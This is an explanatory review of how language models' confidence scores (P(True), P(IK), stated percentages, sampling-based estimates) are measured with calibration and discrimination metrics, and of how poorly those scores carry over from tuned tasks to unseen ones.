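# Language models' confidence in their own answers, and how poorly it carries over to unseen tasks

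## What a confidence score claims and how it is tested

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A chatbot builds its answers by drawing from those probabilities, one token at a time. The answers are fluent whether or not they are right, and someone who reads only the text often cannot tell whether they are. Researchers therefore try to get a confidence score from the model along with each answer. A confidence score is any number between 0 and 1 offered as the probability that the answer is, or will be, correct.

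A user can get a confidence score by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and reading off the probability of the word "True", or by asking it to write a percentage. A developer with access to the model's internals can add a small output layer and train it to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Two 2022 papers shaped how researchers now study the reliability of these scores: *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, and *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, from Oxford and OpenAI.

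Both papers are concerned with honesty. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. Kadavath and colleagues use the word for several properties, including self-knowledge and calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. Calibration alone does not make a model honest because, as Lin and colleagues concede, a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Those numbers would not be evidence of the model's own state.

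The practical reasons for wanting good scores are more mundane. Take two models that each get 90% of questions right. If one of them gives low scores to the 10% it gets wrong, its users know which answers to check, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that this makes it much the more useful of the two. A score can also settle when a model should abstain. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, had medical diagnosis in mind, where an automated system should pass the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Common practice gives developers little reason to care. Most benchmarks award "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess costs nothing, and when Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent models and model families,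 GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, they found dozens of benchmark results and no calibration figures. (They offer this as an illustration and not a full survey. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include calibration.)

### Why the model's own probabilities are not enough

Since a language model already computes probabilities, it may seem to come with a confidence score built in. Multiply together the probability of each token in the answer, given the question and the tokens before it, and the product is the probability of the whole answer:

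$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. This is the sequence probability, which later work often uses as a baseline. It measures the probability of one particular wording, although the same claim can be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking who was the first president of the United States, which a model might answer with "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.5, "George Washington" 0.3 and the long version 0.1. It then names the right man 90% of the time, but no single reply scores above 0.5, and the long version's score wrongly suggests that the model is guessing.

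The probability a model gives an answer depends partly on its wording, and rare wordings lower it most. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked which North American nation has the most people. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "USA". When "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", it assigns the higher probability to "Canada". Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty over tokens from uncertainty over claims. For example, a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the sentence.

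One remedy is to allow only one wording for each answer. If the question lists its options as (A), (B) and (C), the whole answer is a single letter, and the probability of that token is the probability of the answer. Another is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, approximated that sum by sampling. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share as the confidence. By this measure, base models (those with only the initial training on text prediction) were well calibrated nearly everywhere, as long as they answered without writing out their reasoning first. Many of the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, were overconfident.

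Pooling has its own limits. Lin and colleagues note that a complicated claim has too many possible paraphrases to add up. Sampling also requires generating fifty answers when the user wanted one. Even then, the pooled figure measures only how often the model gives an answer. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, a model may give the same wrong answer fifty times out of fifty, with a pooled confidence of 1. Whether that frequency predicts correctness has to be tested for each model and task.

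### Asking after the answer, and before it

The alternative is to ask the model directly. After it has answered, one can ask whether the answer is right. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the option "True" when asked this about a proposed answer. Whether the answer is right depends on the facts, regardless of who proposed it. Before the model has answered, one can only ask whether it can answer the question, which depends on the model. The score for this is P(IK), short for "probability that I know". Its target can be a fraction. For example, if a model answers a question thirty times and is right twenty times, the ideal P(IK) for that question is two thirds.

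A model's confidence estimate should be better after it answers a question than before, because it has more to go on. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a probability of success before and after they answered questions of fact, logic and mathematics. The later estimates were generally closer to the truth and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, presumably because working through a problem reveals difficulties that aren't obvious from the question alone.

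In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT and Claude coding agents (models that use tools to carry out a programming task in many steps) gave less overconfident estimates of success before the work than after seeing the result. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after a look at the finished patch, which seemed plausible. Finished work provides evidence of whether the task succeeded, but it can also raise confidence just by looking plausible, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task.

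Whichever question one asks, a model's confidence scores can lie between 0 and 1 and still not behave like probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions with four options. Exactly one option is right, so the confidences a model gives to each option separately should add up to 100%. Depending on the method of asking, the average total across models was between 135% and 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own.

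### Calibration

What would make the number deserve its name? The standard requirement is that, among the answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. A single answer cannot confirm or refute a score of 0.8, because calibration is a property of a set of answers. The same score can be calibrated on one set of questions and badly off on another.

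Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. If a model answers 70% of a task's questions correctly (its base rate on that task) and attaches 0.7 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. But those scores don't help someone decide which answers to check, because they are all the same.

With finite data one has to group answers of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers in it, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

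$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected agents' stated confidence as they worked through long tasks. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%, giving a bad ECE of 0.46. This equals the difference between the two averages, which happens only when all the groups of predictions with similar confidence err in the same direction, so the agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence they expressed.

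The ECE depends on how one groups the predictions. Guo and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. Lin and colleagues also use groups of equal size, but call the measure "mean absolute deviation". Values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. A more serious weakness is that the constant 0.7 from the example above has a perfect ECE.

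The Brier score repairs this. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. A forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting the true probability. The score also penalizes uninformative confidences, since a constant 0.5 always scores 0.25. It therefore reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero.

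The Brier score can also mislead. If every answer is given the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy $b$ on the task, the Brier score is $b(1-b)$. That is 0.25 on a task where the model gets half the questions right and under 0.05 on one where it gets 5% right. A low Brier score on a very hard task may therefore mean only that the model nearly always fails and its confidence is nearly always low. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results on a set of mathematical word problems.

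### Discrimination

The other thing one can want from a score is that right answers get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. This is discrimination, and the usual measure is the AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

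$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of the right answer and $s^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from another way to compute the same number. Pick a threshold, and plot the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. Sweep the threshold from 1 down to 0 and the points trace a curve, and the AUROC is the area beneath it.

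Only the order of the scores enters into this. Halve every score and the AUROC stays exactly where it was.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) requires both properties of a reliable score and reports that methods which do well on one measure tend to do worse on the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two measures for deployment. That seems too hasty as a general rule. An editor with time to check fifty answers out of five hundred needs only a good ranking. The scores' actual values matter when someone has to act on a single answer or fixes a threshold in advance. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and silence scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds 0.8, so a score of 0.8 needs to correspond to an 80% chance of being right.

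### The same score on a second task

All these measures are calculated on a particular set of questions, and the choice of questions can determine the result. In the simplest test, called in-distribution testing, researchers fit a confidence score on some questions from a task and evaluate it on others from the same task. Guo and colleagues, who studied methods for correcting a network's confidence, explicitly assume that the data for training, fitting and testing all follow one distribution.

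An unseen task is one that supplied no examples for training or fitting the confidence score. Papers usually call such tasks "out-of-distribution". The underlying model's original training may still have included plenty of similar material. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of problem. GPT-3's original training data had certainly included some arithmetic.

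A new task can differ in content, so the signs of difficulty that the score relied on may no longer apply. It can also differ in base rate, the share of questions the model answers correctly. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the types of question used for training and 65% on one of the test sets. A constant score, included for comparison and set to the best value for the training questions, missed the actual accuracy on that test set by 31 percentage points because the questions were easier.

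An invented example shows how the measures can change independently of one another even when the base rate stays the same. On task one, a model gives ten answers. Five have a confidence of 0.8, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.2, and one of those is right. In both groups the confidence equals the fraction of right answers, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.16, because each group has four answers with a squared error of 0.04 and one with a squared error of 0.64. The five right and five wrong answers form 25 pairs for the AUROC. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80.

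On task two, the pattern of right and wrong answers is the same, but the scores of 0.8 drop to 0.3 and the scores of 0.2 drop to 0.1.

| | Task one (0.8 and 0.2) | Task two (0.3 and 0.1) | Constant 0.5, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The ranking is unchanged on task two. The upper group is still right four times in five, but its score is now 0.3, a gap of 0.5. The lower group's gap is 0.1, and the average of the two gaps is 0.30. The Brier score is now 0.29, worse than that of a constant 0.5, which contains no information about any answer. Mapping 0.3 back to 0.8 and 0.1 back to 0.2 would lower the Brier score to the original 0.16, so the other 0.13 comes from the wrong confidence scores. We can work out that mapping here only because we know the outcomes on task two, which we would not know on a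 new task.

Suppose a developer sets the model to answer only when its score exceeds 0.5. On task one, it answers five questions and gets four right. On task two, it abstains from every question, including the five on which it would also have gotten four right.

Real results can look much like this. Kadavath and colleagues trained an output layer on trivia questions alone to predict P(IK). On held-out trivia, its AUROC was 0.864 and its Brier score was 0.151. On arithmetic, which it had never trained on, its AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.194. Because base rates differ between tasks, a cleaner comparison is with a version that had arithmetic among its training tasks. On arithmetic, that version's AUROC was only a little higher, at 0.987, but its Brier score was much better, at 0.042. The trivia-trained predictor already ranked arithmetic questions well, and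 its main weakness was inaccurate probabilities. Its ranking was much worse on a story-completion task, where its AUROC was only 0.606.

Models also do not reliably adjust their confidence when tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from the description alone, before acting, on an easier and a harder benchmark. The estimates had not been fitted to either benchmark. Every model lowered its estimates on the harder one, but by less than its success rate fell. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, the most overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

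## Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, needs no training. Predicting P(IK) requires training, as did a similar True/False score that Lin and colleagues fitted on arithmetic. Kadavath and colleagues started with ordinary multiple-choice tests and built up to this method, using four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used only base models, apart from one side experiment.

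### From lettered options to "True" and "False"

In the multiple-choice tests, the model answered with the letter of its chosen option. Kadavath and colleagues used BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, along with MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), LogiQA (logic problems), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The largest models were generally well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt included five worked examples. It was worse in BIG Bench's original format, in which the model writes out its chosen option in full.

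Calibration and accuracy had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks. The large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was hard for them.

A model can choose from a list by comparing the options, though, so an option can get a high probability because the others are worse, even if the model could not recognize it as true on its own. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which is then the right answer whenever the original last option was right. Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting twenty worked examples in the prompt did not help.

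They then had the models judge one answer at a time. From each BIG Bench question they took the right option and a random wrong one, and asked about each separately in this format:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Proposed Answer: Mercury
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The model should continue with "(A)" or "(B)", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)". On these ready-made options, the 52B model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Half of the proposed answers were true by design, which probably helped, since a model that assigns 50% when unsure will be right on average. In normal use, the share of true answers could be much higher or lower.

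Later researchers often drop the letters and compare the words "True" and "False" directly. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, take the model's logits for the two words (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) and compute

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

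If the logit for "True" is 2 higher than the logit for "False", P(True) is 0.88. Each word can appear with or without a capital letter or a space in front, and Yeom and colleagues use the highest logit among these versions for each word.

### Judging its own answers

Next, Kadavath and colleagues had the models answer questions themselves and put each answer into the same prompt. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (supplying a missing word in a passage), arithmetic, GSM8k (school mathematics problems, solved in writing) and HumanEval (short Python programs). They sampled the answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted.

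A model's own mistakes are harder for it to catch than random wrong options, because it only produces answers it already gives some probability. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, including of their own answers, but judges of every size found smaller models' answers easier to classify. P(True) will therefore look more reliable when tested on a weaker model's answers, or on wrong options written by an examiner, than when a model judges its own answers.

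Showing the model more of its own answers helped. The prompt lists five answers that the model sampled for the question, then asks whether one of them is true. In the paper's example, the question is who the third US president was, the proposed answer is James Monroe, and Thomas Jefferson appears twice in the list. The list improved P(True) significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less on GSM8k and HumanEval. A plausible reason is that repeats in the list show which answer the model gives most often, and long solutions and programs rarely repeat word for word. Nakkiran and colleagues also measured which answer the model gives most often, by counting samples with the same meaning.

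Kadavath and colleagues also used P(True) as a filter, keeping only the answers that scored above 0.5. For the 52B model, these answers were far more accurate than its answers overall, and the gain grew with model size. They plotted the gains but didn't give the figures. They concluded that as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. But whether 0.5 was a suitable cutoff depended heavily on the prompt.

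### Twenty examples from the test task

Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated, and a typical answer scored near 50%. Kadavath and colleagues call this setting "zero-shot", but the prompt for their plotted results contained six fixed worked examples resembling arithmetic, trivia and fill-in-the-blank questions. They used the first prompt they tried, without tuning it. The 52B model's scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones but did not match how often answers were actually right. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong, so a filter at 0.5 would have removed very few.

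They then replaced the six fixed examples with twenty from the task itself. Together with the list of five samples, this gave the best Brier score on every task. The extra examples mainly improved calibration and did less for the AUROC. (The fixed prompt did seem to work better as a filter on GSM8k and HumanEval, possibly because of the long answers.)

This good calibration does not show transfer, because Kadavath and colleagues drew the twenty examples at random from the test set. The prompt therefore supplied labeled answers from the same task on which they measured calibration. Suppose that 14 of the 20 examples are labeled "True". If they are typical, the base rate of true answers is about 70%, give or take 10 percentage points, and one can estimate this from the labels alone. Knowing the base rate can shift all the scores up or down without changing their order, which fits the finding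 that the examples mainly improved calibration. The examples may also have shown the model what counts as correct on the task, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The twenty-example version of P(True) was therefore never tested on an unseen task. The test of the six-example prompt came closer to this, and calibration was poor, even on arithmetic, although two of the six examples were arithmetic problems.

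This hardly matters for a developer with one known task, who can easily label twenty answers, but it does matter for a general-purpose assistant, whose users can ask about anything.

### What preference training does to the probabilities

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of the kinds of response that people prefer. In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly miscalibrated. They were not surprised, since RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earn the most reward.

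A simple correction was enough to undo most of the damage. It divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j / T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If the logit for "True" is 5 higher than the logit for "False", P(True) is 0.99. With $T = 2.5$, the difference shrinks to 2 and P(True) falls to 0.88. With only two options, temperature scaling never changes which of two answers has the higher P(True), so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

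Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature, $T = 2.5$, on three evaluations, and it largely fixed the calibration on all of them. This is mild evidence that the correction transfers to other tasks. But they describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can undo.

OpenAI saw the same pattern when it compared GPT-4's calibration before and after this later training. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the two models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

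The loss of calibration persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. When the researchers read confidence from the option letters, ECEs were between 0.04 and 0.10 for the base models and between 0.11 and 0.42 for the tuned versions in their usual chat format. Most of the increase came from the tuning, and less than 3 percentage points came from the chat format.

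P(True) also got worse, with its ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B. The models judged all four options of each question, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were true. A model that gave every option a score of 0.9 would have had about the same ECE as Gemma.

The chat format introduces another problem because it labels each message as the user's or the model's. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no explicit way to tell their own words from anyone else's. Moving an option from the user's message to the model's reply raised P(True) by an average of 16 percentage points across the six tuned models, and by about 8 for GPT-5.2. The six models had not chosen these options, since all four were inserted in turn, so the label alone was enough to raise the score. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way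 to reduce overconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly miscalibrated. The base model was better calibrated, and so was the version that had learned to imitate example responses but had not yet gone through DPO. They attribute the difference to the fact that text prediction and imitation both use a proper loss, meaning one that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, while DPO does not. They measured confidence by grouping sampled answers, so their result also suggests that the later training affects more than the probabilities of option letters.

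However, instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests models on recognizing what a user is asking for. Across eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning worsened calibration in five and improved it in three. For example, the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.17 to 0.07. The confidence measure was only approximate, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

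Temperature correction was still in use in 2026, when Kumaran, Daw and colleagues applied it in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested four chat models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They chose each model's temperature using 1,000 questions and applied it to another 1,000 from the same set. This is a sound way to correct the scores for one task, but it does not test whether the temperature would suit a different task.

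### Entropy and token loss

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict correctness without asking the model anything. The cheapest signal is the average token loss, which is the negative log probability of each token in the answer, averaged over the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss was an average rather than a sum because harder programming problems need longer programs, and a sum would partly measure length. A low average loss was a somewhat useful sign of a right answer on both trivia and code.

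The other signal is entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary. They sampled 200 answers $A$ to each question $Q$ and estimated

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log p(A \mid Q)\bigr]$$

The entropy of a model's answers to a repeated question is low if the model nearly always gives the same answer and high if its answers vary widely. The idea was that a model that doesn't know the answer will make up a different one each time. This worked reasonably well on trivia, where questions the model got right had lower entropy on average.

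On HumanEval, though, entropy became a worse predictor as the models grew. Larger models solved more problems and often solved the same one in several ways. For example, a program that adds up a list can correctly use either a loop or a built-in function. High entropy can therefore mean that the model can produce many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues found the same decline when they put thirty sampled answers into one prompt and measured the average token loss across them. Neither entropy nor token loss is a probability of being right, so both must be converted to probabilities before anyone can check their calibration.

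Semantic entropy, a later refinement, groups answers with the same meaning before measuring how much they vary. This keeps rewordings from counting as variation, but code remains difficult. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports four sets of results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The AUROC of semantic entropy was about 0.62 or 0.63 in three of them and 0.37, worse than guessing, in the other. Asking the model to state its confidence did better in three of the four.

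Outside code, it depends on the questions whether P(True) or semantic entropy is the better signal. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on several datasets, including SciQ (science exam questions) and SimpleQA. These are the AUROCs for three sizes of GPT-4.1, from smallest to largest:

| | SciQ, P(True) | SciQ, semantic entropy | SimpleQA, P(True) | SimpleQA, semantic entropy |
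|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.769 | 0.708 | 0.644 | 0.725 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.837 | 0.674 | 0.640 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.895 | 0.625 | 0.632 | 0.754 |

On SciQ, P(True) is better for all three models and improves with size. On SimpleQA it is worse for all three, and the largest model does no better than the smallest. I suspect this is because SimpleQA's facts are so obscure. A model that has to invent an answer may also lack the knowledge to reject it, but sampling several invented answers will often show that they differ.

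The effect of model size is clearer in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text. On long answers, methods that sample several answers and compare their meanings had the best AUROC for models of up to 8 billion parameters, while P(True) was best for models of 26 to 72 billion. P(True) also took less computation, about twice that of a plain answer, against five times for sampling. But when the researchers converted the scores to probabilities, they got the lowest ECE on long answers by assigning every answer the same probability, based on the error rate in their calibration data. They attribute this to a change in base rate, which affected ECE more than the choice of method did.

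### P(True) on current chat and reasoning models

On recent chat models, P(True) still ranks answers fairly well, but its values are poor probabilities. Yeom and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in six languages. These are their averages:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.316 | 0.822 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| LSQA (questions about particular cultures) | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
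| MMMLU (MMLU in several languages) | 0.523 | 0.691 | 0.369 | 0.377 |

All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 of a constant 0.5.

P(True) can also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the answer. Yeom and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the language in which they asked whether it was correct. One correct answer in French had a P(True) of 1.00 when they asked in English or French, and below 0.001 when they asked in Chinese or Hindi. This was an extreme case, and on average the language changed the ECE by at most 0.04. They used only open-weight models because they needed access to the logits, and they caution that larger or closed models may behave differently.

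In conversation, P(True) is fairly stable. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that it ranked right answers above wrong ones well, both before and after a follow-up message. It barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, which seems reasonable, since neither adds much evidence. It changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer with a decoy.

There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. P(True) had a Brier score of 0.36 or 0.37, depending on the prompt. That is better than the 0.43 for a score based on average token likelihood, but again worse than giving every answer a confidence of 0.5, which would score 0.25. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares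 reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on short factual questions and finds only minor differences. The researchers suspect that such questions need too little reasoning for a difference to show.

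## Asking the model to state a probability, and how it arrives at one

P(True) requires the model's token probabilities, and companies that sell access to a chatbot often return only its text. Even where the probabilities are available, preference training may have distorted them. Stated confidence gets around both problems. The user asks how likely the answer is to be right, and the model writes a number as ordinary text:

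```
Answer the question, then give the probability (0% to 100%)
that your answer is correct.
Question: Which metal melts at the lowest temperature?
```

If the reply is "Mercury, 95%", the confidence score is 0.95. It refers to the claim, whichever words express it.

The model can state its confidence with the answer, in a later message, or before attempting the question. A number stated beforehand is an estimate of P(IK), since there is no answer yet to assess. The scale also varies. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mostly offers ten phrases instead of a percentage, each with its range, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Each phrase counts as the middle of its range, so "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9) becomes 0.85.

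*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead took the probabilities for such phrases from a survey of 123 people. The paper also tested replacing each probability with the accuracy of the answers given that phrase on a set of calibration questions, which lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.306 to 0.125. But this replacement requires questions with known answers, as did the twenty examples that improved P(True), and answers given the same phrase may be right 60% of the time on one task and 90% on another.

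### Two studies from 2023

Tian and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that chat models state are better than those extracted from them in other ways. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B, with questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were not available for most of these models, so the researchers compared the stated probabilities with an estimate from sampling. They drew ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it.

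They asked for stated confidence in several ways. One prompt requested a single guess with a probability, and another requested four guesses with a probability for each, of which they kept the most probable. These are the ECEs:

| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, sampled share | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
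| GPT-4, sampled share | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling in every case, but on SciQ the difference was small when the model gave a single guess with a probability. Most of the gain on SciQ came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A more mechanical explanation is that four guesses have to share the probability, which lowers the top guess's probability and helps when the model is overconfident. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, asking for four guesses made its ECE slightly worse.

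The advantage was less consistent for other models. Claude 1 was worse calibrated on SciQ when it stated a number than when Tian and colleagues sampled its answers. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, stating a number cut the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071 but raised the temperature-corrected Brier score from 0.156 to 0.186. Reasoning step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested a similar set of models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The tasks included school mathematics, counting objects, working out dates, professional law and business ethics. The models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of 5, and on the mathematics problems their accuracy was far below their stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest that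 the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence, which rarely involves figures as precise as 37%.

Xiong and colleagues also tried prompts designed to lower the model's stated confidence. One had the model rate each step of its reasoning and multiplied the ratings together, so that five steps at 95% each give 77% overall. Another put the answer into a new chat and asked how likely it was to be correct, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Suitable prompts lowered the ECE considerably but helped much less in separating right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.522 for a method that used only the model's text and 0.605 for one that used its internal probabilities. The gap is narrow, as Xiong and colleagues say, but 0.522 is barely better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

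Sampling several answers helped more with discrimination. One of their formulas combines agreement between samples with the confidence stated for each. If the model gives answers $\hat{Y}_1, \dots, \hat{Y}_M$ with stated confidences $C_1, \dots, C_M$, the score for an answer $\tilde{Y}$ is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]\; C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" at 90%, "Canberra" at 80% and "Sydney" at 90%. The score for "Canberra" is 170/260, or 0.65. Each number on its own suggests near certainty, and the disagreement brings the score down.

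The two studies are compatible because Tian and colleagues compared one confidence score with another, while Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence was better than the sampled estimate but still had an ECE of 0.35. Calibration also depends on the task. A model that states 90% confidence after nearly every answer will be well calibrated on trivia if it gets 90% right, but overconfident by 40 percentage points on law questions if it gets half right.

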